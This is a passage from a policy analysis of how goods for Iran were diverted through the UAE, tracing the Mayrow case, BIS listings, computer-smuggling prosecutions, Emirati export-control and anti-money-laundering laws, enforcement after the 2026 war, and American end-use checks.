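Albright and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, write that the United States learned of Mayrow's activities in March 2005 and pressed the UAE to stop them, but that the UAE resisted. Five of the eighteen orders in the Dubai part of the indictment came after that date.

On June 5, 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued General Order No. 3, which named Mayrow and seven related parties, all in Dubai. The order required exporters to get a license to send them anything under BIS authority, including ordinary parts that could otherwise go to Dubai without one. The rule applied whether the named party was the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user, and BIS allowed no license exceptions. In September, BIS's *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2006) added nine names,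 including a trading company in Düsseldorf and a man with addresses in Berlin and Dubai.

The agency's Miami office opened its criminal investigation in July 2006, a month after the first order. Publishing the names may have stopped some sales, but the people at Mayrow also learned from it that American officials were watching them.

The buying continued after the general order. In November 2006, Mayrow allegedly ordered five pneumatic controllers from a supplier in Foxboro, Massachusetts, where the field communicators had come from in May, again using Telectron in Abu Dhabi as the intermediary. Telectron was not on the general order, and BIS did not list it until September 2008. It is unclear whether all the controllers reached Iran.

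The UAE government closed Mayrow in March 2007. That June, BIS added sixteen more names to the order and widened it to cover anyone it had reason to believe had sought bomb components, whether or not they had dealt with Mayrow. On September 17, 2008, the Justice Department unsealed the indictment. Its thirteen counts alleged conspiracy, illegal exports to Iran and false statements about where goods were going.

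The general order had grown to 33 names, added in groups of eight, nine and sixteen. BIS then moved them all to the Entity List and added 75 that had not been on the order, for a total of 108 "persons", a legal term that includes companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). Accounts of this step therefore put the number of additions at 75, more than 100, or 108. The list gained 115 entries because seven of the 108 had addresses in two countries.

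The agency counted only the 75 new names in its September 17 announcement. Iran Watch's *Additional U.S. Actions Against Iran's Proliferation Activities* (2008), a copy of a government statement from the same day, gives the figure as "more than 100". It also reports that the Treasury designated six entities that day for their part in spreading weapons of mass destruction.

The two US orders from 2006 name only five of the sixteen defendants (Mayrow, Majidco, Micatic, Atlinx and Yaghmaei), although Albright and colleagues write that the United States had already sanctioned all sixteen that year. Five more, including Mayrow's general manager, Yahya, must have been added to the general order in June 2007. Another five first appeared in September 2008, and the remaining defendant is not on that month's list. Exporters therefore did not have to treat Yahya as they treated his company until more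 than a year after the company was listed.

Burns (2008), in *And the Winner Is*, a post on an export law blog, pointed out that the UAE now had 36 entries on the Entity List, more than any other country. But 34 of these came from this one rule, and 20 of the 34 (nine companies and eleven people) are listed at what appears to be the same pair of shops in Deira. The UAE therefore ranked first more because of one large investigation than because of dozens of separate smuggling operations.

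### Did the firms reopen under new names?

The *Washington Post* reported in January 2009 that Iranian front companies discovered by investigators "frequently reopen under different names in other locations," as quoted by OpenSanctions, a database of people and companies under sanctions. The report gives Mayrow as an example of a company that investigators discovered, but does not clearly say that Mayrow reopened.

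In August 2004, well before the exposure, Majidco told an American supplier that it had changed its name to Micatic. But the two companies had allegedly bought integrated circuits together that May, so Micatic already existed. Majidco may have claimed the name change to make a different buyer look like an existing customer.

Another possible successor is Hamed Al Fahid Trading Company. BIS first listed it in September 2008, with an address that matches that of Mayrow's shops apart from small differences in wording. It may have opened after Mayrow closed, or it may have been there all along and been left out of the earlier orders.

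The evidence that the business moved abroad is stronger. From late 2006, Mayrow allegedly placed orders through Vast Solution, a company in Malaysia run by an Iranian citizen. After February 2007, Mayrow disappears from the indictment's list of transactions, while Vast Solution's part grows. Albright and colleagues conclude that the Malaysian network gradually replaced the one in Dubai. Vast Solution was already doing business before Mayrow closed, so it was a partner that took over the work rather than Mayrow under a new name.

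For a time, UAE companies continued to handle the orders and the money. In December 2006, a company called Al-Faris allegedly ordered 1,000 integrated circuits from a supplier in Florida. The supplier sent them to Vast Solution in January, and Vast Solution put them on an Iran Air flight. The circuits never entered the UAE. Prosecutors described Al-Faris as a Dubai business, but BIS lists its address in the Ras Al Khaimah free zone.

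The false end users also became more plausible, since a university is a more believable customer for measuring instruments than a trading company in Deira. In early 2007 an executive of Toos Electronics in Tehran asked a New Jersey company about inclinometers, which measure tilt. He allegedly told Vast Solution to name the electrical engineering department of the University of Malaysia as the end user, or "any other company as end-user that you think is better than this." Nine inclinometers went to Malaysia that April. In the autumn Toos bought four more from the same supplier through a company in Britain, and this time the purported end user was the University of Manchester.

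### How many Iran cases involved the UAE?

In 2010, GAO examined a Justice Department list of 30 criminal cases from January 2007 to September 2009, all involving actual or attempted shipments to Iran through intermediaries in other countries. More than half used intermediaries in the UAE, and about a fifth used Malaysia or Singapore. GAO describes the 30 as "firms and individuals" in its summary but as cases or prosecutions elsewhere in the report, which fits the Justice Department list better.

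These proportions depend partly on how American investigators find cases. Some cases began with undercover agents looking for Iranian buyers. This method is good at finding people who ask for fighter parts, but probably worse at finding those who buy common chips from a distributor with no interest in his customers. Some of the attempted shipments never reached Dubai.

In one of the undercover cases, a buyer with ties to the Iranian military tried to obtain about 700 items, including aircraft parts and radar components. He usually introduced himself as a businessman from the UAE. Most of the goods would have needed a license even for their supposed destination, so he gave the American firms false documents and tried to persuade them that they did not need to apply. Investigators told GAO that such buyers may start with small orders of harmless goods to build a relationship with a supplier.

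At least nine of the prosecutions concerned parts for Iran's American-built fighters. Iran bought American military equipment before its 1979 revolution and has needed spares ever since. The Wisconsin Project's chronology includes the case of Reza Tabib, whom an American court sentenced in 2007 for exporting military aircraft parts through associates in Germany and the UAE. It also includes the indictment of Baktash Fattahi and ten others for allegedly sending such parts through the UAE between 2004 and 2008.

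Other cases in the chronology involve goods for industry or for weapons programs:

- Elham Abrishami pleaded guilty in 1997 in a case about $500,000 worth of electronics, including encryption devices, that went to Iran through a Dubai trading company.
- Two men received convictions in 1998 for conspiring to send Iran impregnated alumina, which can be used in making nerve gas. An American court had heard that a Dubai oil equipment company shipped the material.
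- Jirair Avanessian made at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment through a UAE free zone in 2007 and 2008. Such equipment can be used in enriching uranium. The chronology reports the shipments as fact, but does not mention a verdict.
- The FBI described a scheme to obtain more than 105,000 parts between 2007 and 2011 and send them to Iran through a Dubai company belonging to one of the participants, Merdad Ansari. Here too the entry mentions no verdict.

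Goods can be diverted without a front company. The Commerce Department alleged that the Abu Dhabi branch of Mine Safety Appliances, an American maker of protective equipment, re-exported American goods to Iran and Syria 107 times between 2001 and 2005. Anyone who checked that buyer would have found that it was a real branch of the manufacturer.

GAO also found that the destinations exporters entered received little attention. American statistics showed 278 types of goods going to Iran from 2004 to 2008. When the Census Bureau checked the addresses, it found that 97 of these types had gone elsewhere, including military rifles bound for Iraq. Exporters or their agents had filed the wrong country, and the Census Bureau had missed the errors because the shipments were of low value. A false declaration that computers were going to the UAE was therefore unlikely to raise an alarm, since even rifles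 declared for Iran had not.

### Computers

In several cases, Dubai companies have obtained computer hardware for Iran. This hardware is the nearest precedent for the AI servers that American companies now send to the UAE.

| Period | Who supplied Iran | Goods | Role of the UAE | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Mohammad Farahbakhsh | Computer items, allegedly for a missile developer | He co-owned and managed the Dubai intermediary, Diamond Technology | Allegation of attempted export |
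| 2001–2003 | Super Net Computers | Servers, motherboards and computer chassis | Dubai retailer bought the goods and sent them on | BIS denial order, 2007 |
| 2005–2012 | Borna Faizy and Touraj Ghavidel | Computers and related equipment, reportedly worth $12 million | False destination and a UAE freight forwarder | FBI account |
| 2008–2012 | Business Machinery World Wide | Computer equipment, reportedly worth over $30 million | Two Dubai subsidiaries of an Iranian company | Chronology's account, with no verdict mentioned |

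Super Net ordered its goods between September 2001 and March 2003, according to the Commerce Department. In 2007 BIS denied it export privileges, an administrative penalty that bars a company from dealing in goods under BIS authority. Burns (2007) noticed that the company was listed in an online directory of Iranian businesses in Dubai, along with 7,222 others, and recommended the directory to cautious exporters. Most businesses with Iranian owners are not involved in smuggling, so a listing might justify a few more questions, but exporters could not use the directory to decide whom to refuse.

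Super Net was a computer retailer, so an order for motherboards was unremarkable. A retailer can also truthfully say that it sold last month's stock. To show that a particular server had gone to Iran, an investigator would need to obtain the retailer's sales records or find the machine.

According to the FBI, Faizy and Ghavidel, who were on the exporting side, conspired to falsely list the UAE as the equipment's destination and used a forwarding company there to send it to Iran. The scheme was unsophisticated but lasted about seven years.

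Business Machinery World Wide, an Iranian company, brought in American equipment through two Dubai subsidiaries, Servex DWC and Ariana General Trading. A supplier that checked who owned the buyer might have found the Iranian parent, but it would have learned much less by checking whether the buyer had an office. The reported value averages roughly $7 million a year, several times the average for Faizy and Ghavidel.

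The Wisconsin Project chronology does not make clear how investigators discovered the last three cases, and Burns does not explain how they discovered Super Net. None of these accounts mentions an inspection in Dubai. The Super Net scheme lasted one and a half years, the Business Machinery World Wide scheme about four, and the Faizy and Ghavidel scheme about seven. These durations are at least some evidence of how long such schemes go undetected, but they cover only schemes that were eventually found.

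The missile developer in the Farahbakhsh case is the only end user named in the chronology. Iranian offices and universities also need computers, and much of this equipment may have been put to ordinary use there.

Software has also reached Iran through the UAE. The Commerce Department alleged that a company called Engineering Physics Software took part in sixteen unauthorized exports of controlled engineering programs by this route between 2003 and 2006.

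### Cases and listings since 2025

In July 2025, American agents arrested Bahram Ostovari, the chief executive of an Iranian engineering company. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Engineering Company CEO Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics* describes how a UAE company called Match Systech allegedly bought goods for him. Some were railway touchscreen computers containing American Intel processors, and a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped these from Taiwan to the UAE. Others were power supply modules that an alleged co-conspirator at Match Systech ordered from a Massachusetts manufacturer in March 2024. The modules were shipped from Texas.

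The manufacturer's invoice for the power modules warned that the US government had authorized their export only to the stated country and end user. American exporters routinely put this warning on their invoices. It makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance later, but it does not stop him from forwarding the goods. Ostovari's arrest does not prove the charges against him.

In October 2025, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), named 26 companies and three addresses, nearly all for helping Iran or armed groups that it supports. Sixteen of the companies were in China, including Hong Kong, nine were in Turkey, and only one, Royal Impact Trading, was in the UAE. BIS said Royal Impact Trading had diverted American goods to Iran, including items in a control category for chemical manufacturing equipment. BIS and other agencies decide on these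 listings without a trial.

The drone suppliers in that rule were all Chinese. According to BIS, ten of them had helped buy American electronics that investigators later identified in the wreckage of drones operated by Iranian-backed forces, including the Houthis in Yemen. Five more had helped obtain components for drones that Israeli forces recovered from Hamas and other groups around October 7, 2023. Another company supplied drone components to fronts for the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The rule does not connect any of these parts to the UAE.

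In April 2025 the Treasury designated six entities and two people in Iran, the UAE and China for buying drone components on behalf of Qods Aviation Industries, an Iranian drone manufacturer. In November it designated 32 people and entities in several countries, including the UAE, over procurement for Iran's ballistic missiles and drones. Like a BIS listing, a designation requires no conviction. It freezes any property the target has in the United States and generally bars Americans from doing business with the target.

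By October 2025, BIS had adapted since Mayrow by listing addresses, three of them, all in Hong Kong. Any company at one of them now needs a license for many goods, whatever its name. A rule then in force also extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. In 2006, BIS had to name each company in the Deira shops separately. Listing the address would have covered any new firm there as soon as it opened, but not Telectron in Abu Dhabi or Vast Solution in Malaysia.

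Since the UAE suspended trade with Iran in August 2026, traders can no longer openly ship containers from Jebel Ali to Bandar Abbas. The suspension does not prevent a UAE company from paying for goods that travel by another route, as Al-Faris allegedly did when it bought circuits in Florida and had them delivered to Malaysia.

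## What did the UAE change, and did it enforce the new rules?

When the *BBC China* left Dubai carrying centrifuge parts in 2003, the UAE had no law controlling dual-use exports. It now has a broad one, with a licensing agency and prison terms for offenders. American pressure helped produce a law, but for years the government published no list of the goods that law controlled. The UAE acted more firmly when it had its own reasons to do so. It is hard to tell how well officials enforce the rules, because the government has published very little about the shipments it stops or the people it punishes.

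### Pressure from Washington

Few countries had comprehensive controls on dual-use trade before April 2004, when the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt them. Dunne (2012) makes this point in the UAE's defense in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, written for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of European think tanks. He had previously run counterproliferation policy at British customs. In December 2004 the UAE told the Security Council that it expected to finish a draft export law "in the very near future," but this took almost three more years.

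In 2006, the United States and the UAE disagreed over whether to inspect a container in transit to Iran. American officials suspected that it held American aluminum sheeting with a possible weapons use, and asked the UAE to search it. The UAE refused because the container was not bound for the UAE and Emirati officials saw no legal grounds for a search. When the Americans asked again, the Emiratis suggested that the US Navy intercept the ship in the Gulf, and offered information to help. They also suggested a UN Security Council resolution banning such cargo, which would give every port a reason to act.

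Dunne thinks the Gulf states' shared customs law might have allowed an inspection. But the aluminum was not on any international control list, and the Americans had not given the UAE evidence that it was meant for a weapon. Emirati officials therefore could not have seized it even if they had found it. In his view, Washington was asking the UAE to enforce a purely American rule.

In December 2006 the Security Council banned the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods to Iran. Two months later the US Bureau of Industry and Security increased the pressure on countries that handled diverted goods. Its *Country Group C* (2007) proposed a category of "Destinations of Diversion Concern" for countries with heavy transshipment, inadequate export controls and a record of failing to stop diversion. Exporters to such a country could have faced more license applications, stricter reviews and delays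 while officials checked the buyers, which would have hurt honest importers too.

The proposal named no country, but Dunne writes that the UAE was clearly the target. One criterion was that the government was "not directly involved in diversion activities." BIS meant the label for countries whose governments failed to control private traders, and if the UAE was the target, BIS presumably saw it as one of them.

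The threat lasted less than three weeks. *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (Burns, 2007) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department official who had signed the proposal, had told colleagues the UAE would be left out. Padilla made the decision after talks in Washington with the UAE's economy minister and after the Emirati cabinet approved a draft export law. The UAE closed Mayrow General Trading the same month.

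### A law without a list

Federal Law No. 13 of 2007 took effect on September 1. It let the authorities ban or restrict the import, export, re-export or transit of goods for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The law firm Morgan Lewis gives the general penalty as at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $140,000), or both. Trading in controlled goods without a license carried a fine of only 50,000 dirhams, though a prison term was also possible.

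The government amended the law in September 2008. Dunne counts fourteen changes, none of them major, and suspects that officials had rushed the original to relieve American pressure. The law referred to an attached table of strategic commodities, but the table was missing. It also left the types of permit, the records traders had to keep and the rules for inspections to regulations that had not yet been written. When Dunne published his assessment in March 2012, four and a half years after the law took effect, the UAE had still not adopted the regulations or formally published the table, so traders could not look up which goods needed a permit.

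In April 2009 the cabinet approved a Committee for Goods and Materials Subject to Import and Export Control. The foreign ministry chaired it, and its other members came from the interior and economy ministries, federal customs and the armed forces. The committee's Executive Office handled permits and had to work with seven customs administrations, one for each emirate, which used different systems for export declarations. The federal interior ministry investigated export offenses everywhere except Dubai, where the emirate's police and the state security service did so.

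The UAE expanded its detailed control list from nine categories to eleven in July 2020. The list copied those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar bodies, although the UAE belonged to none of them. It is unclear when ordinary traders could first read it. Morgan Lewis had described the list by November 2020, but Al Nuaimi Auditors' *Publication of the UAE Control List for Dual-Use Items*, which mentions a circular from 2022, describes the consolidated list as newly public.

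### The law now in force

The UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* repealed the 2007 law and took effect on January 2, 2022. It requires a permit for the "circulation" of listed goods, which includes importing them and arranging sales between other parties. The table shows how the law treats the main ways of moving goods and technology.

| Activity | Does the decree-law cover it? | Detail |
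|---|---|---|
| Transit and transshipment | Yes, for listed goods | Applies even if the cargo stays under customs control |
| Trade in free zones | Yes | Applies to the whole country, including the free zones |
| Brokering | Yes | Includes deals likely to move listed goods from one foreign country to another |
| Software | Yes, if listed | Counts as goods |
| Electronic transfers | Yes, for documents related to listed goods | Bars anyone from sharing, publishing or leaking them without a permit |
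| Trade in unlisted goods | Partly | Officials can seize the goods in certain cases |
| Remote use of a computer in the UAE | Not specifically | No provision on computing services |

The import permits address the problem of goods bought for stock and resold to Iran months later, which American controls handle badly. Dunne reported that the UAE was considering import permits, which neither the EU nor the United States required, so that officials would know when a controlled item arrived. He saw a possible loophole, because the importer could sell the item to another local company, which could then export it. The 2021 decree-law closes this loophole on paper by requiring a new permit before the holder passes the item to anyone else.

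The rules are harder to enforce for software than for physical goods. Customs officers sort goods by tariff code, but Alaqaileh and Al-Azzeh point out in *Navigating Export Controls* that software and technical data may not have one. An engineer who emails a controlled design to Tehran breaks the law, but the design doesn't go through customs.

The cheap parts that Mayrow bought would also be hard to catch. Officials may seize unlisted goods if they have evidence of a link to weapons, but the decree-law's definition begins with "any weapon" and then gives only weapons of mass destruction as examples, so it is unclear whether a roadside bomb counts. Officials may also seize goods if the end user is on a national or international sanctions list. The implementing regulation, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024* (2024), mentions only national lists in the equivalent clause.

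The permit rules exclude applicants and end users on the UAE's own prohibition lists, so Emirati law does not automatically bar a company on the US Entity List from receiving goods. This also matters for Russia, because the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on it over Ukraine.

An individual who breaks the main rules faces at least a year in prison, a fine of between 100,000 and 1 million dirhams (about $27,000 to $272,000), or both. Courts must confiscate the goods and deport foreign offenders after they serve their sentences. A company faces a fine of up to 2 million dirhams (about $545,000), and a court may close it. The maximum fine would be less than 2% of the $30 million in computer equipment that Business Machinery World Wide reportedly obtained for Iran. The owner of a front company has little reason to fear closure if he can register another, and would probably worry more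 about prison and deportation.

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (15) of 2022* (2022) created the current licensing agency, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency belongs to the foreign ministry and replaced the 2009 committee. Its detailed regulation came only in September 2024, more than two and a half years after the decree-law took effect. Until then, older regulations remained valid where they did not conflict with the new law.

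Under the 2024 regulation, the office has 20 working days to decide on an application, and an application it doesn't answer in that time counts as refused. A permit lasts for at most 60 days and, according to Alaqaileh and Al-Azzeh, covers a single shipment. The office asks for an end-user certificate if it thinks one is necessary, but the companies involved can issue it themselves. Alfred Hempel's company gave a similar promise when it bought Norwegian heavy water.

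During an inspection, officers can compare a container's seal with the number on the bill of lading, open the container in the trader's presence and send samples to a laboratory. These checks can show whether the goods match their papers. The regulation does not provide for visits to the end user abroad after the goods arrive.

The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (141) of 2024* offers informants 3,000 to 25,000 dirhams (roughly $800 to $6,800) for information that exposes illegal trade. People who took part in the trade cannot collect the reward, although a separate provision can spare them punishment if they report it. An employee with a good job at a smuggling firm would have little financial reason to speak up. By contrast, Western agencies got much of what they knew about Khan's network from informants inside it.

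The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* replaced the 2020 control list with one that took effect on November 15, 2025. In *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the law firm Steptoe lists the UAE's commitment to export controls among the reasons the United States eased its rules in July 2026.

### Did officials enforce it?

Traders in Dubai noticed little change at first. *Business as Usual in the UAE* (Burns, 2008) quotes interviews that *The New York Times* published in April 2008, seven months after the first law took effect. Nasser Hashempour, deputy president of the Iranian Business Council in Dubai, said the law "virtually had no effect" and that moving goods to Iran was still easy. A supervisor at a cargo company on an American warning list said he had seen no more inspections or spot checks than before, and denied shipping anything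 illegal.

American officials told the newspaper that some recent Emirati actions had encouraged them, but the details were classified. The traders were only a handful of people, and none could have known about a secret operation. Their account of everyday business is still believable because customs officers had no published list to enforce.

The UAE did stop some cargo. Soon after the law passed, officials detained a ship bound for Iran to check whether chemicals on board violated UN resolutions or the new law, according to a 2008 publication by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, quoted by the UAE's embassy in Washington. In 2008 and 2009 the UAE also intercepted zirconium, aluminum and titanium. All three metals have ordinary industrial uses, but zirconium alloys also encase reactor fuel, and strong grades of aluminum and titanium can be used in centrifuges or missiles.

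In 2009 the UAE seized North Korean arms bound for Iran from the container ship *ANL Australia*. This is good evidence that the UAE was willing to enforce UN sanctions against Iran. It is weaker evidence about dual-use controls, because the UN had already banned North Korean arms exports and officials did not have to determine whether the cargo was meant for civilian or military use.

The UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing* reports that security forces have intercepted "scores of ships" using intelligence from Emirati and foreign agencies. It does not give the number of cases that began with a foreign tip, so it is unclear how often Emirati officers found something on their own. The embassy's account is much better evidence of the political will to act on tips than of an inspection system that can find a crate of circuits among thousands of containers.

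Some of the programs the embassy lists do little against diversion. Under the Container Security Initiative, American customs officers in Dubai's ports help screen containers bound for the United States, but diverted American goods are shipped out of the United States. The Megaports Initiative screens for radioactive material, so it would not detect a microcontroller or an aluminum centrifuge casing.

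The embassy also credits the 2007 law with closing "dozens" of companies involved in money laundering and the spread of dual-use goods. Dunne examined what appears to be the same crackdown. In June 2010, after the Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran, newspapers reported that the UAE had shut more than 40 firms. He found that the authorities had actually used laws on money laundering and terrorist financing to close 41 bank accounts linked to parties named in the UN resolution. If the embassy means this episode, it has counted accounts as companies and credited the wrong law. It may also be including other closures, such as Mayrow's, but it names none.

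Emirati officials had several ways to act without the export law. They could withdraw a company's operating license, cancel its owner's visa or, outside the free zones, persuade the local partner to end the partnership. These methods are fast, and a deported trader can no longer run his business from Dubai. But they involve no public trial where outsiders could learn what the trader shipped and who bought it. Neither the embassy nor Dunne names anyone convicted under the export law or gives figures for permits granted and refused. The lack of published convictions makes the official claims hard to check, but it does not prove that the UAE did nothing.

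Enforcement also depended on whose rules a shipment broke. In 2010 Dubai's police chief, Dahi Khalfan Tamim, called sanctions imposed by individual countries illegal and said Dubai would not enforce them. Dunne describes a more flexible practice, in which officials detained and returned American goods that came directly to the UAE in breach of American controls, but normally let them continue if they came through a third country, as several large EU countries also did. A smuggler could benefit from adding a stop, as Mayrow allegedly did when it ordered through an American manufacturer's offices in Amsterdam and Dublin.

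Overall, Dunne thinks critics expected too much of a young system, and that its gaps had not harmed the UAE's ability to enforce UN resolutions against Iran. Two of the computer-smuggling schemes described earlier ran through Dubai during his research, but they do not refute him, because the United States, not the UN, banned the supply of ordinary computers to Iran. However, he relies heavily on conversations with officials, including Emirati ones, and gives no count of the UN-listed goods that got through.

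European and Emirati officials also told Dunne that smugglers were moving to neighboring Gulf states with weaker controls, which would mean Dubai had become a harder place for them to operate. He cites Oman's port of Sohar, where container traffic grew from 8,225 standard units in 2007 to nearly 100,000 in 2009. But Sohar opened only in 2004, and a new port would have grown quickly even without smugglers.

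### Why the nuclear program was different

The strongest evidence in the UAE's favor comes from its nuclear power program. In April 2008 the government published a policy that promised "complete operational transparency," and it gave up the right to enrich uranium. That meant forgoing the centrifuge technology that Khan's network had sold through Dubai.

The UAE has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2003, which lets inspectors verify the nuclear material it declares. In December 2010 it brought an Additional Protocol into force. The protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to places where the UAE has declared no nuclear material, so that inspectors can look for hidden nuclear work. A 2009 law set up a nuclear regulator, which also advises the export control office on nuclear-related permits and on suspicious goods that customs has detained.

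The UAE accepted these terms because it needed foreign reactors, fuel and experts for its nuclear program. Suppliers worried that equipment sold to the program might end up in a neighboring country's weapons program. Dunne argues that this concern, more than American pressure, drove the progress on export controls after 2008. A South Korean company won the contract to build four reactors.

The promise was also relatively easy to check. Reactors stand at known sites, the state controls the operator, and inspectors can count fuel assemblies. Any enrichment plant they found would break the promise, whatever its purpose. A customs officer has no such simple test for a box of microcontrollers, and the trading company that owns the box may gain by deceiving him. It probably also helped that the inspectors came from an international body the UAE belonged to, rather than from a foreign government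 enforcing its own trade policy.

Dunne's assessment is good evidence that the UAE accepted demanding inspections. He wrote it before any of the reactors had started up, so it cannot show how the program performed once there was spent fuel to account for.

### The grey list

Money laundering gave the UAE another reason to tighten its rules. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against illicit finance, put the country on its "grey list," according to Alhurra's *Did the UAE Enter the War Against Iran… Financially?*. The FATF closely monitors countries on this list while they fix weaknesses in their controls. A listing can make foreign banks more cautious about a country's customers, which is a serious problem for a financial center. The UAE completed all 15 items on its action plan, and the FATF removed it from the list in February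 2024.

These reforms affect the trade in goods because front companies need bank accounts and are used to hide their owners. The 2022 circular mentioned by Al Nuaimi Auditors requires certain businesses outside banking to make sure customers who trade in dual-use goods have permits. The government has also tightened the rules on disclosing a company's real owner, and giving false information about ownership is now a crime.

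By the embassy's account, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. 10 of 2025 Regarding Anti Money Laundering* (2025) makes financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction a separate offense and lets prosecutors use circumstantial evidence to show that a defendant knew what the money was for. The country's financial intelligence unit can freeze funds for up to 30 days. Companies face fines of up to 100 million dirhams (about $27 million) for serious offenses, fifty times the maximum under the export law, so a company that pays for a prohibited shipment may now risk a much larger penalty than the company that ships it.

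Leaving the grey list shows that the UAE satisfied the FATF on an agreed set of financial reforms. The FATF does not inspect warehouses, and if a trader's papers describe an ordinary sale, he can pay for diverted goods through a bank that has followed every rule.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran then fired more than 3,000 missiles and drones at the UAE in five weeks. Most trade across the Gulf stopped. The New Indian Express reports that the UAE recalled its ambassador from Tehran and closed schools and hospitals linked to the Iranian state, saying they had broken Emirati law.

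By early April, the authorities had detained dozens of money changers with links to Tehran and shut their exchange houses, according to *How the UAE Is Cracking Down on Illicit Iranian Finance* (2026), an article carried by The National Interest and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that advocates pressure on Iran. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reported similar arrests. Its sources said officials had closed companies linked to the detained men and told other money changers to leave the country. Some Iranian residents who were abroad found that the UAE had canceled their visas without warning. One man learned of it while in India with his family, whose non-Iranian members could still return.

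Neither outlet is neutral, and Iran International's sources are unnamed. If their accounts are broadly right, the Emirati authorities needed only weeks to find and close dozens of businesses that had reportedly helped Iran move money. The government probably knew about many of them before the war, in which case it had tolerated them at least partly by choice.

The pressure eased after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June. In August, a missile alarm led the UAE to suspend trade and financial transactions with Iran. The two missiles fell into the sea, and Iran denied firing them. It was unclear exactly when the suspension began, and experts told Jewish Insider that the UAE had not yet fully carried it out (*UAE deals major blow in cutting Iran financial ties*, 2026).

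By mid-September, exports to Iran had stopped, but saffron was still arriving by air from Mashhad. eNCA reports that the Dubai branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, was also still receiving customers, although the United States had sanctioned the branch's director in late August. Max Meizlish, a former US Treasury official, warned that billions of dollars from Iran's oil sales could still pass through the UAE in the name of shell companies based in China and Hong Kong. A rule against direct dealings with Iran might not catch payments between companies with no apparent link to the country.

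Mehran Haghirian, a researcher at the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation in London, thinks the UAE suspended trade partly to push Iran back to negotiations and partly to show its alignment with Washington. Neither aim requires a permanent break. He recalls that when the United States tightened its sanctions in 2012, people in Dubai persuaded Abu Dhabi to let the trade continue because it helped the economy. Nasser al-Shaikh, an Emirati businessman and former Dubai official, argues that Iran matters less to Dubai's economy than it did a few years ago, and that in wartime national security comes first.

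## What have American inspections in the UAE found?

The UAE publishes little about the shipments it stops, but American officials carry out their own inspections there. The best public figures date from October 2007 to September 2010, when the Commerce Department completed 210 end-use checks in the UAE with a clear result. About a third or more of the checks in the UAE, Hong Kong and Singapore combined had unfavorable results, but there is no public failure rate for the UAE alone.

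### How a check works

A check begins with a specialist at BIS, who searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for a risky shipment or buyer. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes the steps that follow. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist tries to get documents from the exporter, such as the invoice, the bill of lading and photographs of the goods. An export control officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government. The officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating, and the supervisor makes the final decision.

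There are three main ratings:

- Favorable: the officer could confirm that the end user and the use were appropriate.
- Unfavorable: the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion, or BIS considers the end user unreliable.
- Inconclusive, which BIS now calls "unverified": the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate, nobody could find its office, or it could not show where the goods had gone.

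In the example of the pressure gauges sent from Ohio through Dubai to a Kenyan brewery, an officer in Dubai can visit the trading company and ask for the second invoice and bill of lading. These would suggest that the company had sent a crate to Mombasa, although it could have the papers without having shipped anything. Somebody would have to go to Kenya to check whether the gauges are in the brewery.

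### What the host government has to allow

American officers cannot force entry to a warehouse in Jebel Ali, so BIS needs the cooperation of the company and, in practice, of the government. Its main leverage is over future trade. If BIS cannot check a company, it may review license applications more closely or put the company on the Entity List or the Unverified List, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's guide to the UAE. The Unverified List is a public list of foreign parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm.

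China shows how BIS responds when a government refuses checks. China had allowed none for more than two years when BIS changed its policy in October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Under the new policy, BIS could move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if it could not complete a check within 60 days. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the next year. Kurland (2024), testimony by a senior BIS enforcement official, reports that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks in time.

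China still has to approve each visit, and the visit must take place within 180 days of shipment. Elsewhere, officers have considerable discretion and can check goods for up to five years, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a summary of a congressional report. That presumably includes the UAE, although the summary does not name it. None of these accounts describes the Emirati government blocking a check, and officers generally seem to have gained access, since they completed 210 checks in three years.

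### The 2012 study

GAO's 2012 report on export controls analyzed Commerce Department checks from fiscal 2008 to 2010. Of the 1,412 checks rated favorable or unfavorable, 804 (57%) took place in 13 locations that GAO had identified as transshipment points, partly because they had busy ports or companies on American warning lists. A third of the 804 were rated unfavorable.

The table uses data from GAO's appendices. The Watch List is the Commerce Department's internal list of parties whose license applications need extra scrutiny.

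| Location | Checks with a clear result, fiscal 2008–2010 | Share of all checks | Names on the Watch List, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 210 | 15% | 875 |
| Hong Kong | 179 | 13% | 1,053 |
| Singapore | 125 | 9% | 555 |
| China | 88 | 6% | 4,088 |
| Taiwan | 86 | 6% | 409 |
| Eight other transshipment locations | 116 | 8% | 1,329 |
| Rest of the world | 608 | 43% | 28,540 |

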